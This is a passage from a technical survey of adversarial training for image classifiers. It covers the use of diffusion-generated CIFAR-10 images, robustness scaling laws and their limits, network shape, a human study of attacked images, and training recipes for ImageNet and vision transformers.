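Pang and colleagues found that the gains from their tricks were not simply additive. Their best WRN-34-20 reached 54.39% under AutoAttack, compared with 56.86% for Gowal's network of the same size. Pang and colleagues had not tested weight averaging or SiLU, the two main ingredients Gowal's recipe adds to a well-tuned TRADES.

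## Training on images made by generative models

A generative model learns from a set of images to produce new ones like them. In 2021, groups at DeepMind and Princeton trained such models on the CIFAR-10 training set itself and added the generated images to the data for adversarial training, which removed the need for the withdrawn Tiny Images dataset. On a WRN-70-16, 1 million generated images and CutMix raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 57.20% to 64.25%. In 2023, 50 million images from a better generator and a much longer training run raised it to 70.69%, higher than any earlier network trained with extra real images had reached.

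### From 50,000 images to a million

The method follows robust self-training, except that the new images come from a generator instead of the web:

1. Train a generative model on the 50,000 training images.
2. Train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the same images.
3. Sample new images from the generator and use the classifier to give each one a pseudo-label. Some groups also discard the images on which the classifier is least confident.
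4. Train the robust network on batches that mix real and generated images in a fixed ratio.

An epoch still has 50,000 images. At a ratio of 3:7, 15,000 are real and 35,000 are generated, and the epoch takes no longer than one without generated images.

The best results come from diffusion models. To train one, a program adds random noise to training images, in amounts ranging from barely visible to enough to hide the picture, and a network learns to estimate the original. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, moves it a step towards the network's estimate, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels. Suppose the training set has only two one-pixel images, one black (0) and one white (1). For a noisy value of 0.6, the best estimate is about 0.52 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, because the two images are almost equally likely to have produced that value.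 If the standard deviation is 0.1, the best estimate is almost exactly 1. Early steps therefore determine only the rough layout of an image, and later steps fill in the detail.

Robustness papers from 2021 mostly used DDPM, a 2020 diffusion model, and later work used EDM, from 2022. The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a standard image network extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and DDPM scores about 3.2 on CIFAR-10.

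### Why CutMix needs weight averaging

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal et al., 2021) explains why CutMix raises peak robustness only when combined with weight averaging. With CutMix, robustness holds steady late in training, so averaging weights over a longer period combines more good networks instead of including overfitted ones.

The best averaging settings fit this explanation. With ordinary random cropping, where robustness declines late in training, the best decay rate was τ = 0.9925, which averages over roughly the last 130 updates. With CutMix, it was 0.999, which averages over roughly the last 1,000. Averaging also added more to CutMix (3.1 points) than to Cutout (2.1 points), which does not stop the decline. However, steady robustness during training does not guarantee a large gain over ordinary cropping. Averaging added up to 5.8 points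 to Mixup, but Mixup was so much weaker without averaging that it ended only 0.9 points above ordinary cropping. In the later conference version, Rebuffi and colleagues found clear gains for two more methods that combine patches of images.

CutMix images stay close to the images they come from. Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 CutMix images and searched for the closest match to each among 10,000 training images, the 10,000 test images and the other CutMix images. The closest match was a training image for 84% of them and a test image for only 4%. For the real images that Carmon's group had selected from Tiny Images, the shares were 30% and 29%. Rebuffi's group turned to generative models to get images that, like Carmon's, were less similar to the training images.

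### Which generators help

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, first tried a crude generator whose images are coloured blurs. For each class, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples from it. Adding these samples to the training data raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by up to 0.93 points, with the largest gain when 80% of each batch was real images. The improvement is probably not due to chance, because every share of real images from 50% to 90% gave one, but it is small compared with the variation of ±0.39 points between identical runs.

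They then compared four proper generators, each trained only on CIFAR-10 and each supplying a million images. The neighbour columns repeat the similarity test above with a different measure of similarity:

| Added images | FID | Closest to a training image | Closest to a test image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian samples | 117.6 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 55.37% |
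| VDVAE | 26.4 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 15.0% | 14.8% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 29.3% | 29.2% | 60.73% |

An ideal generator would score a third in each neighbour column, and the remaining third of its images would be closest to other generated images. Most BigGAN images are closest to other BigGAN images. When Gowal and colleagues trained a network on BigGAN images alone, it withstood attacks on about 95% of new BigGAN images but only 43% of CIFAR-10 test images. A network trained on DDPM images alone withstood attacks on about 64% of new DDPM images and about 58% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 54.44% of test images for a network trained on the 50,000 real images.

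DDPM led StyleGAN2 by 2.6 points despite a worse FID, so FID does not fully predict how useful a model's images are for training. The neighbour test ranks the two models correctly, but their scores differ too little to explain much of the gap.

The paper also gives conditions under which training on generated images alone would be as good as training on the true distribution. If the robust network has limited capacity, it is enough that the labelling classifier labels every realistic image correctly and the generator reproduces the true distribution exactly. If its capacity is unlimited, the first condition still applies, but the generator may also produce unrealistic images, as long as it sometimes produces images from every region of realistic ones and never produces adversarial examples for the labelling classifier. A network with enough capacity can fit the unrealistic images without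 misclassifying the realistic ones.

No real generator or classifier meets these conditions, but they imply that larger networks should handle poor images better. To test this, Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN's images as the true distribution and made 99% of the training images Gaussian blurs. When the remaining 1% included all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 was 17 points more robust than a ResNet-18. The classifier that labels the images also doesn't need to be very accurate. Replacing the usual classifier, which has 95.68% clean accuracy, with one that has 74.47% lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 only from 60.73% to 58.15%.

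### The distance between generated and real images

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, approached the choice of generator through a bound. They measure the robustness of a classifier h by the average distance from an image to the nearest point that h misclassifies, and prove that

```
| robustness of h on generated images − robustness of h on real images |  ≤  W
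```

W is the conditional Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing generated images with real images of the same class. The bound follows from the triangle inequality. For example, if a generated image lies 0.1 from its real partner and 0.5 from the nearest misclassified point, the real image's nearest misclassified point is between 0.4 and 0.6 away.

A robust network can therefore fail on real images either because it overfitted to the generated images it trained on or because the generator's distribution differs from the real one. Training on more generated samples can fix only the overfitting.

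Estimating W from samples is hard, so Sehwag and colleagues use a substitute. They train a second network, a discriminator, to tell generated from real images while an attacker perturbs both. Without an attack, even a four-layer network tells them apart almost perfectly for every generator, so ordinary discrimination says nothing about which is best. As the attack radius grows, accuracy falls towards 50%, and it falls sooner if the two kinds of image lie close together. Their measure, ARC, is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line. To check it, they trained a ResNet-18 on a million images from each generator, without any real ones, and tested it on CIFAR-10:

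| Training images | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real images | – | – | 48.7% |
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranks all seven correctly, and FID does not. The order of the last three may be partly luck, because their accuracies are so close. ARC also has weaker support from theory than from the table. The paper proves that W is at least four times ARC, so W must be large when ARC is large, but it can also be large when ARC is small. And since ARC requires an adversarially trained discriminator at every radius, it probably takes at least as much compute as training one classifier on the generated images and measuring its robustness directly.

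The discriminator can also pick out the individual images that look most real. Choosing them instead of random ones improved robust accuracy by an average of 0.5 points for one norm and 0.2 for the other, far less than the difference between generators.

A WRN-34-10 trained with 10 million DDPM images reached 60.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network. StyleGAN images lowered the result to 52.5%, although StyleGAN2 images had helped in the DeepMind experiments. Gowal and colleagues had tuned the share of real images for each generator, which may partly explain the disagreement.

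Sehwag and colleagues also repeated Carmon's randomized smoothing experiment with generated images. At an l_∞ radius of 2/255, these images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 66.2%, compared with 63.8% for Carmon's 500,000 real images.

### A better diffusion model

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept the method almost unchanged but replaced DDPM with EDM. They used a class-conditional version of EDM, which generates an image of a given class. That class serves as the image's label, so no classifier is needed to assign one.

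Their experiments with different models and samplers show how much image quality matters. All used a WRN-28-10, a million images and 400 epochs:

| Source of the images | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older diffusion model, its own sampler | 10.06 | 86.97% | 60.53% |
| Older diffusion model, EDM sampler | 2.98 | 88.09% | 61.46% |
| EDM, no class input, 20 steps | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |
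| EDM, class-conditional, 5 steps | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| EDM, class-conditional, 10 steps | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| EDM, class-conditional, 20 steps | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |

Among diffusion models, a lower FID mostly went with higher robust accuracy, unlike in the comparisons with other kinds of generator. The class input also seems to help in a way other than lowering FID, likely by making the labels more reliable. Ten-step images made with it gave results 0.36 points better than twenty-step images made without it, despite their worse FID. That difference is three times the standard deviation of 0.12 that Wang and colleagues measured over five identical runs. Using more than 20 steps did not further improve FID or robustness.

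The older model with the EDM sampler has about the same FID as DDPM, and training on its images gives 61.46% robust accuracy, close to the 60.73% from DDPM images in the 2021 experiments. Most of the difference between 60.73% and 63.35% therefore comes from the images and their labels rather than from other changes in the training recipe.

### Quantity, overfitting and training time

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images, again for a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs. The columns give AutoAttack results at the best checkpoint and at the end of training:

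| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by nine points when training uses no generated images, and it disappears with about 500,000 of them. In the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues, a million DDPM images stopped this decline, but a million from BigGAN or VDVAE did not.

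The gains are small beyond a million images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but the length of the run explains it at least as well. A run of 400 epochs with 35,000 generated images per epoch uses 14 million images. It therefore never uses most of a pool of 50 million, and could hardly do better with that pool than with one of 20 million.

Larger pools of generated images become useful with longer training. With 20 million images and a larger batch size, extending the run from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%, with no sign of overfitting. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best result from 54.57% to 53.13%. Much of the benefit of generated images thus comes from letting the network train far longer before it starts to memorise.

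Training on generated images also changed which other settings help. CutMix lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 points, and none of the five augmentations tested beat ordinary cropping and flipping. In TRADES, raising β from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy by one point and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points, and going beyond 5 gave no further robustness. Larger batches helped, although Pang's study of training settings had found that a batch size of 128 worked best without added images.

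### The WRN-70-16 sequence

The headline results all use the same architecture, but much else differs between the runs:

| Added images | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 200 | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| None, with CutMix | 512 | 400 | 87.25% | 60.07% |
| 1 million, DDPM | 1,024 | 400 or 800 | 86.94% | 63.62% |
| 1 million, DDPM, with CutMix | 1,024 | 800 | 88.54% | 64.25% |
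| 100 million, DDPM | 1,024 | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 1 million, EDM | 512 | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 5 million, EDM | 512 | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| 50 million, EDM | 1,024 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

(The two DeepMind papers report the same 1-million-image network with different numbers of epochs.)

The first seven points, from 57.20% to 64.25%, come mostly from the generated images. CutMix added 2.9 points on its own, but only 0.6 when the generated images were already in use. Training time alone does not explain the gain, since Rebuffi and colleagues retrained the network for 400 epochs without added images and got 57.17%.

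Increasing the pool of DDPM images from 1 million to 100 million added 1.9 points, but the run with the larger pool was also two and a half times as long. That run could not have used the whole pool, because it trained on 100 million images in total (2,000 epochs of 50,000) and some of those were real.

The last step, from 66.11% to 70.69%, is the best comparison of generators at this size. Both runs used the same batch size and number of epochs, and the better one used half as many generated images. Wang and colleagues also used label smoothing, which had added 0.5 points on the smaller network, so not quite all of the 4.6-point gain comes from the generator. Even their shortest run, with 1 million EDM images and 400 epochs, beat the earlier result of 64.25%.

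The gains have held up under other attacks. RobustBench lists a best known robust accuracy of 70.69% for the last network and 66.10% for the one trained on 100 million DDPM images. For the 2021 networks, Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed.

On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a WRN-70-16 at 30.03% robust accuracy without added images, 34.64% with 1 million from DDPM and 42.67% with 50 million from EDM. The total rise is 12.6 points, slightly less than the 13.5 on CIFAR-10. Going from 1 million DDPM images to 50 million EDM images adds 8.0 points, compared with 6.4 on CIFAR-10. EDM's advantage in FID is also larger on CIFAR-100, where EDM scores 2.09 and DDPM 5.58.

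These results require a lot of computation. By Wang and colleagues' timings, training the large network for 2,000 epochs takes about two weeks on eight A100 graphics processors, and sampling 50 million images takes another four and a half days on four of them.

### Why images from the same data can help

Images from a generator can be more useful for adversarial training than the 50,000 images the generator was trained on, even though its only other source of information is what its designers built into it. This is possible because adversarial training makes poor use of the original images. In a run without added data, the network memorises individual images instead of extracting the information they contain. By the end, the share of images on which it withstands attack is nearly 60 percentage points higher for training images than for test images.

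Other networks extract more from the same data than a robust network does. An ordinary classifier reaches about 96% clean accuracy, far above any robust network trained without added images, and training on its pseudo-labels transfers some of what it learned to the robust network. A diffusion model learns which combinations of shapes, colours and backgrounds are plausible. If it minimised its training loss perfectly, it would generate only the 50,000 training images, just as it would generate only 0 or 1 in the two-pixel example. A real network can't fit the data that closely, so it also generates images that lie between the training images, and most of these are plausible. A robust network has to be right throughout a ball around each image, so it gains more from these new images than an ordinary classifier would.

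If this explanation is right, generated images should help less when real ones are plentiful or when the classifier is too small to fit the data it already has. The ImageNet results are consistent with this. With 5 million generated images, Gowal and colleagues gained 0.9 points on a ResNet-152 but only 0.2 on the smaller ResNet-50.

Generated images can be better for training than selected real ones. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 63.05% robust accuracy by training a WRN-28-10 for 800 epochs with Carmon's 500,000 real images. Wang and colleagues reached 63.96% with a million EDM images, using the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs. The generator has the advantage of producing only images of the ten classes, whereas some of Carmon's images show none of them.

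### Is "no extra data" a fair label?

RobustBench lists networks trained on generated images as using no extra data, and notes how many synthetic images they used. For CIFAR-10, this is literally correct. Rebuffi and colleagues confirmed with the developers of the public VDVAE and DDPM models that these had seen only the CIFAR-10 training set. This also makes leaks from the test set much less likely than with Tiny Images, which contained the test images. Some outside information does enter when researchers choose between generators using FID, which is computed with a network trained on ImageNet, but its influence is probably slight.

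The label could be misleading on other datasets, such as Tiny ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100,000 training images. A WRN-28-10 trained on it without generated images has 21.56% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues raised this to 23.40% by adding a million images from an EDM trained only on Tiny ImageNet, and to 31.30% by adding a million from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet. Most of the larger gain comes from real images outside the Tiny ImageNet training set, which influence the classifier through the generator.

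Even where the "no extra data" label is accurate, it covers entries that differ greatly. A small PreAct ResNet-18 trained with 100 million DDPM images has 58.63% robust accuracy on RobustBench, more than the 57.20% of the WRN-70-16 trained without added images. Comparing losses or architectures within this category therefore requires separating the networks trained with generated images from those trained without them, and checking how long each one trained.

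## Scaling up models, data and compute

Wang's 70.69% robust accuracy took 50 million generated images and about two weeks of training on eight processors. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested how much larger networks, more images and more computation could improve the results of the same recipe. Their WRN-94-16, trained with 300 million generated images, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They also fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from the size of the network and the amount of training data. These formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computation is used for training.

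The WRN-94-16 still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 l_∞ leaderboard in April 2026, but at least one published network has scored higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports 74.97% for a vision transformer, a different type of network. The leaderboard did not list that result in April 2026 and seems to have fallen behind the literature, since the copy that *VanillaBench* uses has no entry for this test later than 2024.

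### The formula and how it was fitted

Bartoldson and colleagues varied three things:

- **Network size.** They used eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters (N).
- **Number of images.** Each network trained on 5 million to 100 million generated images (D) and saw almost every image only once.
- **Image quality.** Five of the seven sets of images came from EDM, run with 5 to 20 sampling steps, which gave FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.82. Two newer generators reached 1.76 and 1.65.

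The rest of the recipe was Wang's, including TRADES with β = 5, ten attack steps and weight averaging, though the batch size and learning rate depended on the number of images. After more than 230 runs, they fitted this formula for the TRADES loss L on attacked test images:

```
L  =  6.69 / N^0.24  +  B' / D^0.23  +  E'

with  B' = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)
      E' = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16
```

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the network trains on more images. E' is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Worse images raise E' and lower B', so adding more of them reduces the loss less.

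They fitted the constants in two stages. The first stage used 28 of 40 runs on images from the best generator to fit all the constants except the two exponents on 1 + FID. It left out the other 12 runs, which trained small networks on many images, because these underfitted and ended with a higher loss than the formula predicts. Including them changed the constants only slightly. The second stage fitted the two exponents using three of the EDM sets. The formula then accurately predicted the losses of runs on two other sets not used in the fit.

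Training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications in the run, is about 7,822·N·D. For language models, the usual factor is 6. The factor is much larger here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and because a ten-step TRADES update takes as much compute as 27 forward passes, compared with 3 for an ordinary update.

### Reading the curve

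For the WRN-94-16, N is 366 million and D is 500 million, since the network saw many of its 300 million images twice. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are

```
size term   6.69 / N^0.24   ≈ 0.059
data term   7.53 / D^0.23   ≈ 0.075
floor       E'              ≈ 0.561
loss        L               ≈ 0.695
```

A straight line fitted to the trained networks converts loss to robust accuracy under PGD-40:

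```
robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L
```

That gives 73.6%. Accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about a point lower, so the prediction is roughly 72.6%, and the actual result was 73.71%. The network may have done better because one in eight of its training images was a real CIFAR-10 image. The published constants are also rounded to two decimals, which could shift the prediction by a point.

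More compute can reduce only the size and data terms. If it is divided between them in the best way, their sum falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.117. Ten times the compute therefore closes 24% of the gap between the current accuracy and the limit, and closing half of it takes about 370 times the compute. The table shows the compute needed for several levels of robust accuracy under PGD-40, worked out from the published constants:

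| Robust accuracy | With current images (FID 1.65) | With perfect images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^20 |
| 80% | 7 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^21 |
| 85% | unreachable | 3 × 10^24 |
| 90% | unreachable | unreachable |
| Limit | 83.7% | 89.8% |

Because of the rounding, these estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The WRN-94-16 took about 1.4 × 10^21 operations to train. Reaching 80% would take nearly 5,000 times as much compute with current images, but only about four times as much with perfect images. If the formula is right, better generators are far more promising than larger training runs.

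Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would reach about 90% robust accuracy, and that matching them would take 10^30 operations even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. With the rounded constants, the predicted robust accuracy at that budget is only 88.7%.

### A smaller network on the same budget

Since compute depends on the product of N and D, a smaller network can train on more images for the same cost. The formula implies that Wang's WRN-70-16 was too large for the number of images it saw. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with about the same compute:

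| Network | Parameters | Images seen | Training compute | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang) | 267 million | 100 million | 2 × 10^20 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 2 × 10^20 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The WRN-82-8 is 0.9 points more robust than Wang's network and needs about 70% less computation to classify an image. The WRN-94-16 is another 2.1 points more robust, but it needs nearly seven times the training compute and over four times the parameters of the WRN-82-8, so the smaller network is the better choice for most uses.

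Only part of the 0.9 points comes from the better split between model size and data. The WRN-82-8 trained on images from three generators, two of them slightly better than Wang's EDM. If image quality were equal, the formula would predict a gain of only about 0.4 points. The result is still a useful test of the formula, because the fit left out small networks trained on many good images, such as the WRN-82-8.

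People who plan to use a network heavily can make it even smaller. According to the formula, halving the optimal size while keeping the same loss raises training compute by only about 10%, though training requires more than twice as many images.

One of the other networks trained on 300 million generated images and no real ones. It reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy, both higher than those of Wang's network, which had trained on real and generated images. The classifier still depended on real images indirectly, because the generators had trained on them.

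### Network shape

The formula describes a network only by its number of parameters, but networks of the same size can be deep and narrow or shallow and wide. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for the best shape by adversarially training many randomly generated networks with about 26 million parameters each. They divided the width of each stage (its number of channels) by its depth (its number of blocks) and averaged this ratio over all stages but the last. The most robust networks had averages between 7.5 and 13.5.

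For example, ResNet-50, a standard network, has a ratio of 32. Peng and colleagues replaced it with a network whose first three stages have 5, 8 and 13 blocks and 36, 72 and 140 channels. Its ratio is (36/5 + 72/8 + 140/13) / 3 ≈ 9.0. They also recommend three other changes:

- The first layers should scan the image in overlapping windows and shrink it gradually, instead of cutting it into separate patches.
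- Each block should include a squeeze-and-excitation unit, which strengthens or weakens whole channels depending on the image.
- SiLU should replace ReLU.

They then applied these rules to Wang's recipe on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Network | Generated images | Original design | New design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |
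| WRN-34-12 | 1 million | 62.83% | 65.71% | 2.88 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

The gain shrinks as the network and the training set grow. The gain in the first row is also inflated, because Wang's own WRN-28-10 had reached 63.35% with the same number of images, batch size and epochs, and the gain over that baseline is 1.8 points. The 71.07% in the last row was the highest result on the leaderboard until the WRN-94-16 surpassed it, but a gain of 0.38 points from a single pair of runs is weak evidence for the design.

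Shape may also have helped the WRN-82-8. Its ratio is 14.8, just above the range Peng and colleagues recommend, while that of Wang's larger WRN-70-16 is 34.9. We therefore can't tell from the WRN-82-8's result how much of the benefit came from more images and how much from a better shape. The scaling law has the same problem, because it is based on eight networks that differ in shape as well as size.

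### How far to trust the extrapolation

The formula is based on regular runs of up to about 2.5 × 10^20 operations. A prediction for 10^25 operations goes 40,000 times beyond that data and rests on several assumptions.

The most important is that a floor exists at all. The formula includes the constant E', and the fit only determines its value. Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which takes the lowest loss reached at each level of compute and draws a power law through these points. This curve has no floor. A third method adds a limit on how much extra images can help when their quality is poor. The three methods give these predictions for 10^25 operations and images with an FID of 1.76:

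| Method | Predicted loss | Robust accuracy (PGD-40) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 0.50 | 88% |
| Main formula | 0.61 | 80% |
| Limit from image quality | 0.63 | 79% |

The accuracies come from the same straight line as before. Bartoldson and colleagues say that all three methods lead to similar conclusions. All three do support their advice to train smaller networks on more images, but they lead to different conclusions about the limit. Even the two methods with a floor give different limits for perfect images, 89.8% and 86.8%.

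The conversion from loss to accuracy is also uncertain. A straight line fits the trained networks very well, but their losses were all far above the supposed floor. The line would give an accuracy of 126% at zero loss, so the relationship must bend somewhere, and nobody knows whether it does so before the loss reaches the floor.

The constants also apply only to Wide ResNets. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 302 million parameters on 500 million images, drawn with repetition from a mixture of Wang's 50 million EDM images and the CIFAR-10 training set. For a Wide ResNet of that size, the formula predicts about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points below the transformer's result. A different architecture can evidently have a different scaling curve, and perhaps a different limit.

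"Perfect images" is another uncertain idea. Earlier comparisons of generators showed that FID doesn't always predict how useful images are for training. A generator that copied the 50,000 training images would have an FID of zero when measured against them, but its output would be no better than the original dataset. In the formula, an FID of zero represents an unlimited supply of new, realistic images, which no experiment has tested. The formula also leaves out any benefit a generator provides beyond its images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also trains the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features, and reports consistent gains in robustness on top of those from generated images.

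The choice of attack matters less. No attack listed on RobustBench has reduced the WRN-94-16's robust accuracy below its AutoAttack result, though a stronger attack could lower the whole curve.

A smaller study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023), trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the best AutoAttack accuracy grew only as compute to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise robust accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%, whereas the main formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a gain of 2.5 points for a tenfold increase from 10^21 operations. The two results are compatible because Debenedetti's networks trained with at most 1 million generated images. The extra compute went into larger networks, more attack steps or longer training, with hardly any new images.

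Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce the WRN-70-16 that Gowal's group had trained on 1 million DDPM images. They rebuilt the training program from the published description and code and checked it carefully, but got 59.92% instead of 63.58%. This 3.7-point gap is larger than the three-point gap between the WRN-94-16 and Wang's network. Small details of a training program can therefore matter as much as a sevenfold increase in compute, and a scaling law fitted with one program may not apply to another.

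### What people see in the attacked images

If the limit is real, one possible reason is that some attacked images no longer show the class on their label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with the 2,629 test images that the WRN-94-16 misclassified under AutoAttack, including 632 that it gets wrong even without an attack. Three members of the research group classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the original. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

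On average, the three people classified 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the whole test set at 90.46% by assuming that people would classify all of the other 7,371 images correctly.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class. The attack had given these images features of another animal, such as a bird, a deer or a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

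Changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value are supposed to be barely visible, but they can fool people when the attack targets a robust network. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with patterns that mean nothing to people. A robust network has learned to ignore most of those patterns, so the attack must alter features the network relies on, such as edges, textures and colours. People rely on these features too, and an image of 32 × 32 pixels contains little other detail for them to use. Earlier experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) also found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones.

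If nobody can classify the 727 invalid images, the highest possible score at this radius is 92.73%. Leaving them out of the test raises the WRN-94-16's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Invalid images account for 28% of the network's errors. At least some participants could still recognise the class in the other 72%, so most of the gap is a failure of the network rather than a flaw in the test.

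A network could exceed 92.73%, but only by giving answers that people would consider wrong. As in the strip example, the test penalises correct answers in balls that contain images of another class.

The true number of such balls is also uncertain. The attack searched for images that fool the network, not people, so some of the 7,371 balls in which it failed may also contain misleading images, which would lower the limit. But the participants also misclassified some of the originals, so some of the 727 images were probably unclear before the attack, and a smaller radius would not fix them. The study had only three human participants, all from the group that ran it. The close match between their 90.46% and the formula's 89.8% may be partly luck, since both numbers could easily change by a few points under different assumptions.

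Even so, the study weakens the usual assumption that a radius of 8/255 is too small to change an image's true class. It supports Pang and colleagues' criticism of the standard robust error, at least for a small share of images.

The same problem can arise during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the weaker ten-step training attack made look like something between a horse and a dog, although its label was still "horse". They suggest removing such images from training but did not test whether this helps.

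## Adversarial training on ImageNet and with vision transformers

Most of the gains so far come from Wide ResNets trained on 32 × 32 pixel images. ImageNet has much larger photographs and 1,000 classes, and its best-performing networks have other designs. Robust accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255 rose from about 38% in 2020 to 59.6% in 2023, mostly through newer networks and better training settings. In 2024 it reached 71.0%, with a larger network and about a thousand times as many training images. Weight averaging makes almost no difference at this scale, and the main ImageNet studies don't use the TRADES loss.

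### What changes on ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, which networks usually process at 224 × 224 pixels. Each image then has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as in CIFAR-10. The usual l_∞ radius is half as large as on CIFAR-10, but with more values to change, a perturbation can reach a Euclidean length of 6.1, compared with 1.74 on CIFAR-10. The attacker can also aim at 999 wrong classes instead of nine. Robust accuracies on the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

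ImageNet has 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so researchers save computation by training with one to three attack steps instead of ten. Each image then needs two to four forward and backward passes per epoch rather than eleven.

RobustBench tests ImageNet networks on 5,000 validation images, so one percentage point of accuracy corresponds to 50 images. When accuracy is near 50%, the sampling error is about 0.7 points.

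### A light recipe for transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through attention layers, which can pass information between any two tokens. A convolutional network applies small filters at every position, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. A transformer has to learn this from data, so people usually train it with heavy augmentation, including Mixup, CutMix, random distortions and random erasing of image regions.

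These settings work badly in adversarial training. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, used them on XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million parameters, and got 28.70% robust accuracy. A ResNet-50 of about the same size had reached 35.51%. They looked for better settings on a subset of 100 classes, then applied three changes one after another on the full dataset, training with a one-step attack:

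| Settings for XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer settings | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| + attack radius grows to 4/255 over the first 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| + light augmentation (cropping, flipping, colour changes) | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| + weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Dropping the heavy augmentation accounts for most of the 13-point gain. Clean accuracy barely moved, as with weight decay on CIFAR-10.

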